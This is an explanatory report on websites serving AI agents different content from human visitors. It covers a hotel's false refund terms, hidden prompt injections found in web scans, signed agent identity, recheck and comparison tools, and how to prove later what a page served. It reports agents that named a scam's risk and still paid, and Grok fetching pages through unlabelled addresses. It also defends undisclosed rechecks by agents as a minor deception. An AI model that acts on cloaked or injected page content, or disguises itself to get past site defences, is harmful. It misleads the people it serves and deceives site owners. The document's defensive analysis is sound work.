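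In April 2026, Google published a similar scan of several Common Crawl archives. It found pranks, attempts at promotion, and a few crude attempts to steal data or delete a user's files. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't say how many there were, so the increase could be ten cases or a thousand. Traps for agents are still rare, at one host in 87,000, though Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which covers this scan and one by the security company Forcepoint, describes the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with them.

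Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 used its own security data to identify 22 techniques for delivering or disguising instructions. One script waits until the page has loaded, then decodes a hidden instruction and inserts it, so a scan of stored page code could easily miss it. Unit 42's examples can't show how common these techniques are, because they don't come from a known sample of the web.

None of these scans could show that a site was cloaking. Common Crawl contains the pages sent to its own crawler, CCBot, so it would not include an instruction sent only to ChatGPT-User, as Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge. It might include an instruction sent to every AI user agent, but the scan would count that as ordinary hidden text.

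Their results may include an example of this problem. When the researchers revisited pages with a browser in January 2026, 1,583 of the 4,608 instructions in the pages' visible structure were gone. They recognised that the sites might have changed or might be treating automated browsers differently, so they checked again with an ordinary browser window. That check can't rule out a site that shows the instruction only to CCBot. A second visit under CCBot's name would have helped to distinguish such sites from ones that had changed. Most of the missing instructions were probably deleted, since the researchers mention expired listings and changed forms.

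### What the comparison could not see

The October 2026 study avoids this problem by comparing two copies, but it covers only about a week. It also examines only text, so it would miss a false price inside an image. It excludes login, shopping-cart, search and legal pages, which may well contain a hotel's cancellation terms or the final price of a room. Its sample of popular sites also probably contains few of the pages where lying to an agent would be most profitable.

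A smaller test in August 2026 compared visits with and without a cryptographic signature. According to Chen and colleagues, a developer who writes as Zulwatha visited 300 sites both ways and found a handful of Markdown copies and one hidden passage. This fits the larger study, but 300 sites are too few to reveal much about rare behaviour. If four sites in 4,705 send agents special text, a random sample of 300 has about a 77% chance of containing none of them.

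The imitated agent requests would also have missed any altered page that a site served only to agents with a verified network address. The team could look for such pages only through Anthropic's fetcher, which they used to request 326 URLs, mainly to check whether each page was returned at all.

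## Verified agent identity and more precise targeting

Sites served Anthropic's real fetcher most of the pages they had refused to software that only used its name, probably because many sites check more than the name. AI companies and CDNs are now introducing a stronger check, a cryptographic signature on each request. An honest hotel could use the signature to let real assistants in and keep impostors out, but a dishonest one like the Miramar could use it to show "free cancellation" only to real assistants.

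### Checking a network address

The simplest check is to compare a visitor's IP address with the list the AI company publishes. An impostor who fakes a listed address never receives the page, because the server sends it to that address.

A site without a list can use a reverse lookup. The site queries the domain name system, the internet's directory of names and addresses, for the name assigned to the visitor's address. If the name ends in the AI company's domain, the site looks up that name and checks that it leads back to the same address. The second step is necessary because anyone who controls an address can give it a misleading name, but only the AI company can add names to its own domain.

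Both checks suit a large company with its own addresses. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) explains why they work less well for others. Dedicated addresses are expensive and may have a bad reputation from earlier use. An agent on a rented cloud computer uses the cloud company's address, so a published list does little to show who is using that address.

### Signing a request

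Meunier, who works at Cloudflare, and Major, who works at Google, propose that agents sign their requests using RFC 9421, an existing standard for signing web messages. The usual name for this scheme is Web Bot Auth. If Ana's assistant used it to open the Miramar's page, it would work like this:

1. The assistant's developer creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a file at a fixed address on its own website.
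2. The assistant's software uses the private key to sign a short text containing the hotel's domain, the address of the developer's website, the current time and an expiry time.
3. It sends the request with three extra headers. They contain the signature, a list of what the signature covers, and the address of the developer's website.
4. The hotel's server, or its CDN, downloads the public key from that website unless it already has a copy.
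5. It checks that the key matches the signature, that the signed domain is the hotel's, and that the signature hasn't expired.

The result can be verified, invalid or unverified. "Unverified" means the server couldn't get the key, perhaps because the developer's website was down. Meunier and Major advise sites not to treat such a visitor as either genuine or fake.

The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. Until then, anyone who obtains a copy of a signed request may be able to reuse its signature. A signature that covers only the hotel's domain works for every page on the site, so the draft advises agents to sign the specific page as well. Patton (2025), a Cloudflare engineer, worried that even this might not be secure enough and proposed tying the signature to the encrypted connection on which the agent sends it.

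The draft also requires sites to store each key together with its source. Otherwise, an impostor could publish a key on its own website and visit the Miramar once, so that the hotel's server saves the key. On its next visit, the impostor could sign with the same key but give OpenAI's website as its own. A server that looked up the key without checking where it came from would accept the impostor as OpenAI. OpenAI couldn't detect this, because the server would never contact OpenAI's website.

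A valid signature proves only that the sender had a key published at a particular web address, not that the sender is honest or that Ana authorised the request. Anyone can register a domain and sign requests from it, so a site still has to decide which domains to trust. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a standard file that describes an agent's identity, purpose and expected rate of requests, but the agent's operator writes the description.

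Anyone who steals the private key can also impersonate the agent. The developer can remove the public key from its website, but other sites will accept the stolen key until they refresh their copies, which could take a day in the draft's example.

### Who uses signatures

Web Bot Auth is already in use but isn't yet a finished standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on it. The group adopted the draft by Meunier and Major as an official document on 1 September 2026. The draft expires in March 2027 unless the group replaces it, which is normal for an IETF draft.

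Willison found that ChatGPT's agent was signing its requests by August 2025. In *The age of agents*, Lee announced that Cloudflare would recognise signed agents, with partners including the remote-browser firm Browserbase and Goose, an agent from the payments company Block. According to Lohe and Allen in *Securing agentic commerce*, Visa and Mastercard use Web Bot Auth to help merchants recognise approved shopping agents. Cloudflare (2025) said American Express planned to use it too.

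A small developer can sign requests without buying IP addresses, but may still struggle to get access to important sites. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* criticises Cloudflare for making operators apply for its list of trusted agents, follow its policies and generate enough traffic. Cloudflare has good reason to vet agents, since a signature is no evidence of good behaviour, but requiring a minimum amount of traffic favours large companies.

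### What honest sites gain

Many sites don't know who their automated visitors are. *Web Bot Authentication Use Cases* (Needham and Craig, 2025) reported that about 23% of requests to the BBC's website came from bots, but said that inaccurate identification made the scale of bot traffic hard to assess. With signed requests, the BBC could admit a search company's crawler and refuse a scraper using the crawler's name. It could also limit each operator's requests separately, even if the operator changed its IP addresses.

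Signatures can help trace abuse when several companies share the same infrastructure. Meunier and Major give an example in which the remote browser and the agent controlling it each sign the request, so the site's logs identify both. Perplexity argued that Cloudflare had blamed it for the traffic of other BrowserBase customers. Signatures wouldn't have settled that dispute, because a missing signature wouldn't prove that a request came from someone else. A company trying to get around a block would presumably leave its requests unsigned.

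### What a deceptive site gains

The same signature check removes much of the risk of being caught lying to agents. Unlike a bot detector's estimate, it would mistake almost no ordinary visitors for agents, so hardly anyone would see the altered page and be able to screenshot it.

Requiring a signature also keeps most outside testers from seeing what the site shows agents. Lane and Schmalbach found *Time*'s advertisements by using the names of AI bots, but they couldn't have signed as OpenAI. A tester also can't collect one of OpenAI's signatures on her own website and reuse it on the Miramar's, because the signature covers the domain it was made for.

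Here is what the Miramar would send under each kind of rule:

| Visitor | Rule based on the name | Rule based on the signature |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's browser | No refunds | No refunds |
| A researcher's software using the assistant's name | Free cancellation | No refunds |
| The real assistant, working for Ana | Free cancellation | Free cancellation |
| The real assistant, working for a researcher | Free cancellation | Free cancellation |

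The last row shows that outsiders could still check. A researcher can ask the real assistant to open the page, and the hotel can't tell her request from Ana's. If the assistant works in a remote browser that provides screenshots, she can compare them with what she sees in her own browser. But she has to use the AI company's product within its limits, and checking thousands of sites this way would be much harder than running her own software.

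Sites can already target some fetchers this precisely by their published addresses. Signatures make this easier and extend it to agents on rented computers. A preview version of Cloudflare's documentation lists a "signedAgent" variable that a site's own code can read, so the Miramar's developer could choose the cancellation line with a single condition.

The effect could be greatest for agents in users' own browsers, which are otherwise the hardest to recognise. If these agents started signing their requests, a site could distinguish an agent's requests from those its user made a minute later.

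In their draft, Meunier and Major list serving bots different content as one use for signatures, and leave each site to decide how it responds. Nottingham (2026) describes the practice in more detail in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*, a draft that expired in October without becoming an IETF document. A site might give extra information to a bot it trusts, or reduce or modify what it gives to one it doesn't. Nottingham says anecdotal evidence suggests that reducing or modifying content is more common, and gives the example of site owners who don't want bots to have their prices. Withholding a price can be legitimate, but "modify" could also cover giving a false one.

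There seems to be no public report of a site using a signature to decide whom to deceive. Zulwatha's small comparison of signed and unsigned visits is only weak evidence that the practice is rare, because a site that wanted to mislead ChatGPT's users would check for OpenAI's signature, which an independent developer can't produce.

### Identifying the person behind the agent

A signature identifies the agent's operator, which may have millions of users. If one of them commits fraud, blocking the operator also blocks the rest, including what Cloudflare calls "honest ones who just want to order pizza".

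Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), published on 5 November, covers remotely hosted personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots, according to Rijo (2026) in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*. Cloudflare argues that a website sees the agent but not its user, and so bears the cost of disputed orders and of articles read without anyone seeing an advertisement. It proposes a four-level scale of user identity and announces a coalition to develop standards, called Trusted Agent Delegation, without naming its members.

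The standards are still a proposal, but Cloudflare's customers can already use Hashed User ID to act against one user of a shared agent. Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection (Early Access)* describes this feature, which a site's owner has to switch on. When someone logs in, Cloudflare turns the username or other main credential into a code. The code is different on every site, so two shops can't use it to recognise the same customer. The site's owner can use the code to look up a user's activity or block that user.

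Because the code comes from the login, it should stay the same whether Ana uses her browser or an agent. A hotel where she has an account already knows who she is, but the code makes it easier for the hotel to combine her history with the fact that an agent is visiting for her. The hotel could then use both to set her price.

Suppose the Miramar's records show that Ana often books at the last minute. When an agent logs in to her account, the hotel adds €15 to the usual €140:

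| Account | In a browser | Through an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's | €140 | €155 |
| A tester's | €140 | €140 |

Charging Ana €155 whether she or her agent visits would be ordinary personalisation, and she could see the price herself. Here the hotel charges more only when her agent visits. A tester with another account would find nothing wrong, even one who worked for the AI company and could use its real agent. To find the difference, someone would have to check the price from Ana's account both directly and through the agent at about the same time.

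Cloudflare describes the Hashed User ID as a tool against fraud and doesn't suggest using it to set prices. A hotel could also do all this without Cloudflare, with its own login records and any method of recognising agents. The Hashed User ID would give more sites the necessary information in a convenient form.

Another Cloudflare product could identify users who haven't logged in. Fortune (2026) reports that it gives a person a permanent web address as an identity, which can be pseudonymous. She can assign it to several agents so that merchants know who they work for. Cloudflare points out that merchants struggle to offer free trials to agents without a stable identity, because one person can run dozens of them. The identity could therefore get Ana a better deal, such as a free week, but a merchant could also use it to charge her more. If she uses the same address everywhere, even under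 a pseudonym, merchants could combine their records about her, which the Hashed User ID prevents.

Meunier and Major advise against using a signing key that belongs to one person, because sites could track that person with it. They recommend keys for a company or a role. These keep sites from tracking individual users by signature, but sites can still track users by any identifier their agents send separately.

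### Visits without a signature

The most direct way for an AI company to find a page meant only for signed agents is to visit it again without a signature. The second visit would have to look like a person's. If the two copies give different cancellation terms, the company has evidence of cloaking.

Bing does something similar for search, but no AI company seems to have announced such a programme for agents. Meunier and Major's draft would allow it, because signing is voluntary and a missing signature is not evidence of evasion. Cloudflare's proposed principles for AI bots are a bigger obstacle, because they say bots should identify themselves truthfully and avoid deceptive behaviour, and a bot posing as a hotel guest does neither. An exception for a small number of announced audits seems reasonable, as long as the AI company uses the copies only for comparison. Otherwise, a company could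 call any disguised visit an audit. These audits would still miss a price that depends on Ana's account.

An agent could also wait to sign until a site asks, because the draft lets a site refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signature. Ana's agent could read the hotel's page unsigned and sign only when booking. The hotel couldn't then use a signature to choose which terms the agent read first, although it might still recognise the agent in other ways. If the terms changed once the agent signed, the agent would have both versions. But many sites might refuse to show the page until the agent signed, leaving the agent with no unsigned copy.

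### Credentials without a name

To stop abuse, a site may only need someone it trusts to vouch for a visiting agent, without knowing which agent it is. With anonymous credentials, an issuer gives a visitor tokens that the site can check but that neither the site nor the issuer can trace back to that visitor. The issuer can limit abuse by limiting how many tokens each visitor gets. PC Gamer's *'Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot'* quotes Cloudflare describing the aim as proving "behavior without proving identity".

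Two versions were under development in 2026. One, the IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), is an early draft published in July that has not had significant security analysis, according to its introduction. The other, PACT, is a project by Cloudflare and browser makers. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* explains that a site could issue the tokens to a customer it already knows, for example from past purchases. The customer's browser could then show another site that a human is involved without revealing the customer's identity or browsing history, according to SecurityBrief US. TechRadar reports that PACT is also meant to recognise legitimate visits by some bots.

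A token that certifies a well-behaved bot hides which bot it is but still reveals that the visitor is a bot. The Miramar could offer false terms to every visitor with such a token. A token that people's browsers and their agents both use would be much better, because the hotel couldn't use it to tell Ana from her assistant. Outside researchers could have one too, so the hotel would again risk showing a tester the altered page.

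Even with a shared token, a site could still recognize an agent from other features of its visit, so the agent would also need to look like an ordinary browser. Honest sites would then be unable to send it Markdown unless it asked, and would find it harder to hold a particular AI company responsible for what its agent did. That loss of accountability seems acceptable when an agent only reads a page, but less so when it spends money.

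### Rules for sites that accept signatures

The last option is to keep agents' verified names and put obligations on the sites that use them. A site that accepts signed agents could be required to give them the same prices, terms and facts that it gives people, and to disclose any other differences in what it shows them.

Web Bot Auth doesn't seem to include such a rule. Meunier and Major leave the treatment of signed requests to each site, and Cloudflare's principles for AI bots put obligations on bots. Cloudflare's November post comes closer. Its central principle, as quoted by Rijo, is that the business relationship between users and sites "must be upheld regardless of intermediation". Cloudflare uses this mainly to argue that sites need to recognise users and hold them accountable. But if Ana has the same relationship with the hotel when she uses an agent, the hotel should also offer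 her the same cancellation terms.

Visa and Mastercard are well placed to introduce such a rule for purchases, because merchants already have to follow their rules to accept their cards. The rule would cover the hotel's price and refund terms, but not a false biography or a biased product review on a site that sells nothing.

Someone would still have to compare the pages. A CDN could do this without disguised visits, because it often delivers both the signed agent's page and the ordinary visitor's. It could even compare the two prices in Ana's account. Cloudflare doesn't seem to have proposed this, and the company would have to inspect customers' private pages to police the websites that pay it.

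## Checks an agent can make before relying on a page

No CDN or card company seems to compare the agent and human versions of a page on users' behalf, so checking is left to the AI company whose assistant repeats the hotel's terms and to Ana, who may pay for the room. Both can check the page before the task ends.

### A second fetch as an ordinary browser

Chen and colleagues recommend that answer engines also fetch pages as a browser and flag any text that appears only in the agent's copy. For Ana's question about the Miramar, this could work as follows:

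1. The assistant reads the page under its own name and drafts an answer.
2. It lists the facts on which the answer depends, here the price and the cancellation terms.
3. It requests the page again as an ordinary browser, from an address that doesn't belong to the AI company.
4. It looks for the same facts in the second copy.
5. If they differ, it fetches both copies again, and if the difference persists, it tells Ana about both versions.

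Comparing a few facts is easier than comparing whole pages, because "free cancellation" and "no refunds" are clearly different answers to Ana's question.

The second fetch doubles the requests and makes Ana wait longer, so an AI company might reserve it for prices, refund terms and similar facts. It should set that rule in advance. *WebFovea* (2026), which describes an agent that browses by screenshot, warns that a model is often confident when it is wrong and can't reliably decide when to check.

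Comparing the agent's copy of a page with a second copy requested as a human visitor can also fail, because the site may classify the second visitor as software. Chen and colleagues found that 10.4% of the sites that served a real Chrome browser refused software that identified itself as Chrome but didn't run a full browser. After a refusal, the agent has only one copy and can't tell whether people see a different page.

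A worse failure occurs if the Miramar hotel's site recognises the second visitor as the same company's software and sends it "free cancellation" again. The assistant then sees two matching copies and becomes more confident in a false statement. A mismatch is therefore more informative than a match, although it can have an innocent cause, such as the hotel selling its last refundable room between the two requests.

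### Tools that compare copies now

SPLX noted that nothing in its résumé test compared the page the AI tool read with the public one. No company behind a major AI assistant seems to have announced such a check.

An agent can check a page's address with tirith, a free security program for coding agents and terminal users, before using the page. Tirith requests the page under six names, including Chrome, ClaudeBot and ChatGPT-User, and warns if any copy differs much from Chrome's.

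The comparison is crude. According to its source code (*cloaking.rs*), tirith fetches the page once under each name and removes scripts and a few other parts that often change. It then adds up the lengths of the words that appear more often in one copy than in the other, and reports cloaking if the total is above ten characters.

The Miramar's change would score at least 25, so tirith would catch it. But changing a price from 140 to 120 could score only 6 and be missed. A new headline would probably cause a false alarm, because tirith doesn't request the page as Chrome a second time to see how much it ordinarily changes. Tirith also ignores the status code, so it would report most refusals as cloaking.

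Some research systems compare two views of a page, but both come from the same copy. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a second model checks the first model's reading against the screenshot or the page's code. *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) compares code with appearance inside the browser to find hidden text. The Miramar's altered page would pass both tests because "free cancellation" appears both in the code and on the screen.

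### How many visits to recheck

An AI company could recheck a random sample of visits instead of all of them. Suppose it rechecks a share *q* of its agents' visits, and a site sends altered pages on *n* visits. The chance that the company rechecks none of them is (1 − *q*)^*n*, so the chance of catching the site is:

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If the company rechecks 1% of visits and the Miramar hotel alters its page 300 times, the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − 0.99^300, or 95%. If the hotel recognises nine in ten rechecks and sends them the altered page too, only 0.1% of visits get a useful recheck. The chance then falls to 1 − 0.999^300, or 26%, and the hotel would have to alter its page about 3,000 times for the chance to return to 95%.

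This calculation assumes that the company picks visits at random, that the hotel can't predict which ones, and that every unrecognised recheck reveals the difference. Its least realistic assumption is that the hotel has a nine-in-ten chance of recognising each recheck, regardless of whether it recognised earlier ones. A hotel that recognises the company's checking software once will probably recognise it every time, and then the chance of catching the hotel is close to zero. The company would need to vary its browsers and connections to prevent this.

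The audit can also flag honest sites. Suppose 100 of 100,000 sites cloak, each site gets 300 visits, and 1% of the rechecks of honest sites show a difference for innocent reasons. The audit would catch about 95 of the cloaking sites but flag about 2,950 honest ones, so a first mismatch should lead to more rechecks before any penalty.

Random rechecks would deter hotels more than they would protect Ana. If agents randomly recheck 1% of visits, a hotel that serves them altered pages misleads about 99 users, on average, before the first recheck.

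### Cloaker Catcher and the user's own browser

The most useful copy to compare against is the one Ana's own browser would receive. An assistant that runs on a company's servers could ask an extension in her browser to open the page too. The hotel could hardly tell this visit from one by Ana herself.

Duan, Wang and Lee (2017), in *Cloaker Catcher*, built an early system of this kind to protect people from search-engine cloaking. It trusted the crawler's copy and looked for deception in the user's, so an AI company would have to reverse the roles. It worked like this:

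1. When someone clicked on a Google result or advertisement, a Chrome extension checked whether the page was on a list of known good or bad addresses, or whether the person had visited it before. If so, it needed no comparison.
2. Otherwise, it sent the page's address to a server that visited pages as a crawler, five times at hourly intervals.
3. The server sent back a compact model of the crawler's copies, including how much they varied.
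4. The extension compared this model with the page in the browser and flagged the page if it was too different.

The extension compared pages using a 64-bit fingerprint made from each page's words, pairs of words and groups of three words. A second fingerprint described the structure of the page's code. Similar pages produce similar fingerprints, so the extension could measure the difference by counting the bits that didn't match.

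On 6,503 labelled pages, the system detected 97.1% of the cloaked ones and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the rest. But Duan and colleagues collected these pages by imitating crawlers and users, so the figures don't measure how well the system would catch sites that check network addresses, and a main reason for building it was to catch such sites. Processing a page typically took a few hundred milliseconds or less, not counting the time to download the model.

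Cloaker Catcher would miss the Miramar's lie because, to avoid false alarms, it ignored differences of up to 15 bits in the text fingerprint beyond the page's normal variation. Changing two words in the middle of a 1,000-word page affects about nine of its roughly 3,000 single words, word pairs and three-word groups, which would change only about two bits. The first person to visit a new page also got no warning, because the server began crawling the page only after receiving a query from that person's browser.

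The system kept the content of people's pages on their own computers, but it sent the server the address of each page it had to look up. An address alone can reveal, for example, that someone is reading about a particular illness. Duan and colleagues suggested sending addresses in batches to hide which page a person had opened, but didn't build this.

To reveal less, an assistant's server could send Ana's browser the words "free cancellation", and the extension could search the page for them and report only whether it found them. The AI company already knows that she asked about the Miramar, so it would learn little more. Comet protects privacy much less, since it sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity.

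This check requires Ana to install the extension and leave her computer on, which defeats part of the purpose of an agent that works while she is away. The check could also expose her browser to a malicious page she would never have opened herself.

### Is an undeclared check deceptive?

A site owner could reasonably object that a second fetch disguised as a person's visit is deceptive, especially if the site's terms forbid automated visits. Owners already receive a lot of disguised traffic. PPC Land's *AI agents caught masquerading as humans to bypass website defenses* reports that when a researcher at the security company DataDome asked xAI's Grok to fetch one page, the site received 16 requests from 12 addresses, none labeled as coming from xAI or Grok. An agent's disguised second fetch would look much the same to the owner.

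Chen and colleagues didn't label their study's requests, because a label would have changed how sites responded. Instead, they visited only public pages, waited at least two seconds between requests to the same site, and never logged in or solved a puzzle meant to keep bots out. They also planned to notify affected sites at least 90 days before releasing their data.

An AI company could follow similar limits and use disguised visits to recheck only pages that a site had already sent to the company's declared agent. Sites that refused the agent would then never get a disguised visit, and honest sites would reveal nothing new, because the second copy of a page would have the same facts as the first. The check would still deceive site owners about who was visiting, but this seems a small wrong compared with letting hotels mislead guests undetected.

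The legal position is less clear. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the appeals court in the Comet case accepted that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court concluded that the user is the one who accesses Amazon. This helps the legal case for a check made through Ana's own browser, but not for one that an AI company sends from its own servers.

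The court left its ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). But the ruling was about computer crime laws and didn't limit Amazon's right to regulate access through its terms of service. The law firm Pearl Cohen expects future disputes to center on those terms, so a site might be able to forbid even a check through the user's browser.

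An AI company could avoid much of this dispute by announcing in advance that it rechecks pages and recommending only businesses that agree to this. The Miramar would then know that rechecks happen, but not which visits are rechecks.

### Why filters miss a false price

Many defences for agents look for instructions hidden in web pages. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) illustrates their limits with two versions of a website that sells airline tickets for £100. One includes an instruction to ignore competitors, even cheaper ones, which a filter can recognise. The other promises a 90% refund after three days. An honest seller could write the same promise, so a filter can't tell from the text whether it is false.

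Training a filter to find instructions can make it worse at detecting false facts. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a detector tested on passages containing false statements, such as the wrong number of episodes in a television season. It flagged 14.3% of these passages before training and 0.7% afterwards. The detector had learned to detect instructions that conflicted with the user's request, and a wrong episode count is not an instruction.

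Tests of these filters can leave out false facts too. In one experiment, *BrowseSafe++* (2026) uses a model to mark any attacks that invent facts needed to answer the user's question, because the experiment is meant to test instructions alone. A filter could therefore do very well in such a test and still miss a false claim of "free cancellation".

### Comparison with other sources

An agent needs evidence from another source to recognise a false statement. Schlichtkrull tested 19 models on 60 invented cases in which a search had returned a misleading document. The model had to decide whether to include the document in a summary for the user. Without help, the models included 62% to 98% of these documents.

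| Model | No help | With a fact-check | With a fact-check and a warning about the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 43.3% | 0.0% |

These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be more sceptical. The cases were also fictional, so the test presumably supplied the fact-checks and left out what may be the hardest part, which is finding them.

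An agent may find little elsewhere to check the Miramar's refund terms against. A booking site might sell the same room at a different rate with different conditions, so a mismatch wouldn't show that the hotel had lied. The site might also copy its description from the hotel, so a match would prove little. A search engine's summary of the page could be more useful, because the Miramar shows Googlebot the true refund terms, but the summary might be out of date or omit them.

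Each search also takes time and money. Schlichtkrull suggests that agents check only some claims, for example by skipping those where little is at stake. Ana's assistant might not check whether the hotel has a garden, but a €140 refund is probably worth one more search.

### Showing the user the passage

Before an agent spends money or gives out personal data, it can show its user the sentence it is relying on, with a link to the page, and wait for approval. The agent's own caution is a poor substitute for that approval. *ScamWorld* (2026) tested agents built on six models. They completed nearly all their tasks on legitimate websites but fell for scams in 11% to 35% of their runs on fraudulent ones. They fell for 28% of the scams that asked for a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a wallet.

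In 220 of the 492 runs in which a scam succeeded, the agent mentioned a specific risk before taking the final step. One agent questioned a rental deposit to a private owner but went ahead. A rule that requires the user's approval for every payment would have stopped these agents, and it works even when an agent notices nothing wrong. This matters even more for cloaked pages, because an offer like the Miramar's free cancellation gives an agent no reason for suspicion.

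Approval takes some of Ana's time, and if her agent asks too often, she may start approving requests without reading them. She also has to open the link in her own browser, not the agent's. If she finds a difference, saving both versions could help in a later dispute.

The agent can make this check quicker by linking to the exact words it relied on, since most browsers support links that scroll to a chosen phrase and highlight it. If Ana followed a link to "free cancellation", her browser wouldn't find those words on the Miramar's ordinary page and would open it at the top with nothing highlighted. This can also happen when a page shows everyone the same text but loads it late. Even so, the missing highlight would give her a reason to look for the cancellation terms before she paid.

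## Proving later what a page served

Suppose Ana's agent books a double room at the Miramar for €120, with payment on arrival. When she gets there, the receptionist asks for €140. Her agent reports that the page listed €120, but the receptionist opens the same page, which lists €140, and says the price hasn't changed all year.

Ana has to prove three things. The first is that the hotel's server sent the page with the lower price, and that her agent didn't misread the page or make the price up. The second is that the server sent it on the day of the booking, not during a sale last winter. The third is that the server sent €120 to her agent but €140 to other visitors. Without the third, the hotel can admit the first two and say that someone mistyped the price and corrected it an hour later.

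A record of one copy of the page can show where it came from and when it was served, but proving that the site treated agents and human visitors differently requires at least two copies, and most records cover only one. How much of this Ana would have to prove in court depends on the legal claim she makes.

### Logs and screenshots

The company behind Ana's agent may well have a log of the visit, with the page's address, the time, the headers the agent sent and the text the model received. That would be good evidence for anyone who trusts the company. But the company could change 140 to 120 in its log, and it isn't neutral, because if the page listed €140, its own model made the mistake. A screenshot is no better, because Ana could edit the price with her browser's developer tools and take a picture in under a minute.

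According to a proposal for a community group at W3C, the web's main standards body, existing tools for logging agents' behaviour don't cryptographically guarantee that a log is complete or authentic. The group would explore open formats for agent session records that anyone could check independently.

A company can make its log harder to change unnoticed by giving an outsider a hash of each entry on the day of the visit. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing a single character of the file changes the code. If the company rewrote the price after Ana complained, the new entry wouldn't match the old hash. But the hash wouldn't show whether the entry was true when the company wrote it.

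### Web archives in court

The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library, has no stake in Ana's dispute over €20. Its Wayback Machine holds dated copies of web pages, which lawyers often use to prove what a site used to contain. But like Common Crawl, it stores only what sites send to its own crawler. Unless the Miramar's developer put that crawler on the list of AI agents, the archived copy lists €140 and appears to confirm the hotel's story. The copy could help Ana only if she had separate proof of the page her agent received and the two dates were close. It would then be evidence that another visitor got a different price.

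American federal courts don't require much to admit such a copy. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires enough evidence to support a finding that an item is what the party presenting it claims (Grimm, Capra and Joseph, 2023). This can be testimony from a witness who knows about the item, circumstantial evidence, or a description of a process that produces accurate results. *What Every Judge and Lawyer Needs to Know About Electronic Evidence* describes the judge as a gatekeeper who makes only the initial decision on authenticity; the jury, or whoever else decides the facts, makes the final one.

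When archived pages are used in court, someone usually has to explain how the archive works. In *United States v. Bansal* (2011), the government used archived pages to show what several online pharmacies had offered. An Internet Archive employee testified, and the appeals court agreed that this was sufficient, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *Gone But Not Forgotten* (2018). Another federal appeals court approved archived screenshots after the archive's office manager described how it captures pages. Page Vault, which sells web captures for use in court, describes in *Specht v. Google* a case where the trial court excluded archived pages because nobody had provided an affidavit about the archive's reliability. The appeals court upheld that decision. The Fifth Circuit ruled in 2022 that Wayback Machine evidence isn't self-authenticating, as Austin reported on the website eDiscovery Today.

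The archive sells affidavits for this purpose. In 2019 it charged $250 per request, $20 or $30 for each page address and another $100 for notarisation, according to LexisNexis (2019). At those rates Ana would pay at least $270 to dispute €20. The affidavit would reliably show what the archive's crawler received, but no archive employee can testify about what the hotel sent to her agent.

### Publishers that block the archive

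Archived copies of news sites are also becoming harder to get. In January 2026, Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* reported that the *Guardian*, the *New York Times*, the *Financial Times* and many Gannett papers were blocking the Internet Archive or limiting its access. The publishers feared that AI companies would take their articles from the archive instead of from their own sites. According to Engadget's *Publishers are blocking the Internet Archive*, the *New York Times* complained that the Wayback Machine gives "unfettered access" to the newspaper's content without authorisation, including to AI companies.

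In April, Lozo (2026) cited a count of 241 sites that denied access to the Internet Archive's crawler. By May, more than 340 local news outlets were restricting it, including papers owned by McClatchy, Advance Local and Tribune Publishing (Deck and Tameez, 2026). European media are also restricting access, according to heise online's *Fighting AI training*. No publisher had confirmed to Deck and Tameez that an AI company had scraped its articles through the archive.

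In cases like *Time*'s advertisements for agents, an archived copy of the ordinary page would be independent evidence that human readers never saw the advertisement. If a publisher blocks the archive, outsiders have to rely on copies they made themselves, and the publisher can question those.

### Why an encrypted connection leaves no proof

TLS, the protocol almost every website uses to encrypt its connections, doesn't solve Ana's problem. It prevents anyone from altering a page on its way between two computers, but it gives nobody else a way to check what those computers sent.

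When the agent connects to the hotel's server, the server proves its identity with a certificate, and the two computers agree on secret keys for that connection. Each uses these keys to encrypt its messages and add a checksum. If a message arrives with a correct checksum, the agent can be sure it came from the hotel, because only the two computers have the keys and the agent didn't write the message itself.

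A judge can't rule out that the agent wrote the recording. According to TLSNotary, an open-source project that tries to solve this problem, anyone with the agent's keys can change 140 to 120 and calculate a new checksum. The altered recording would pass every test that the real one passes. Ana needs a digital signature, which only the holder of a private key can make but anyone can check. TLS doesn't give servers a way to sign the data they send.

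### Signed HTTP exchanges

Google engineers designed a format, called a signed HTTP exchange, that puts a site's signature on a page. They designed it to make pages load faster, not to provide evidence. It let Google Search load a page from Google's cache before the user clicked, while the browser displayed the publisher's address. According to Hempenius and Mullins, in *Signed Exchanges (SXGs)*, this made the largest item on a page appear 300 to 400 milliseconds sooner on average.

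The signature works as follows, according to Yasskin (2020), in *Signed HTTP Exchanges*:

1. The site calculates a hash of the page's content and puts it in one of the response's headers.
2. It uses a private key to sign the page's address, the status code, the headers, a start date and an expiry date.
3. Anyone with a copy can check the signature against the site's certificate, and then check the content against the hash.

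If the Miramar had signed the page showing the €120 price, Ana could prove where it came from without trusting her agent's operator. Changing the price in her copy would change the hash, and she couldn't sign the new hash without the hotel's private key.

It is less certain when the agent received the page. A signature is valid for at most seven days, after which browsers have to reject it. If Ana had also saved the certificate, an expert could still confirm later that the hotel's key had produced the signature. But the signer sets the date, and Yasskin warns that someone with access to the signing system can enter any date. Anyone can also pass on a signed page until the signature expires, so the agent may have received it after the signature's start date.

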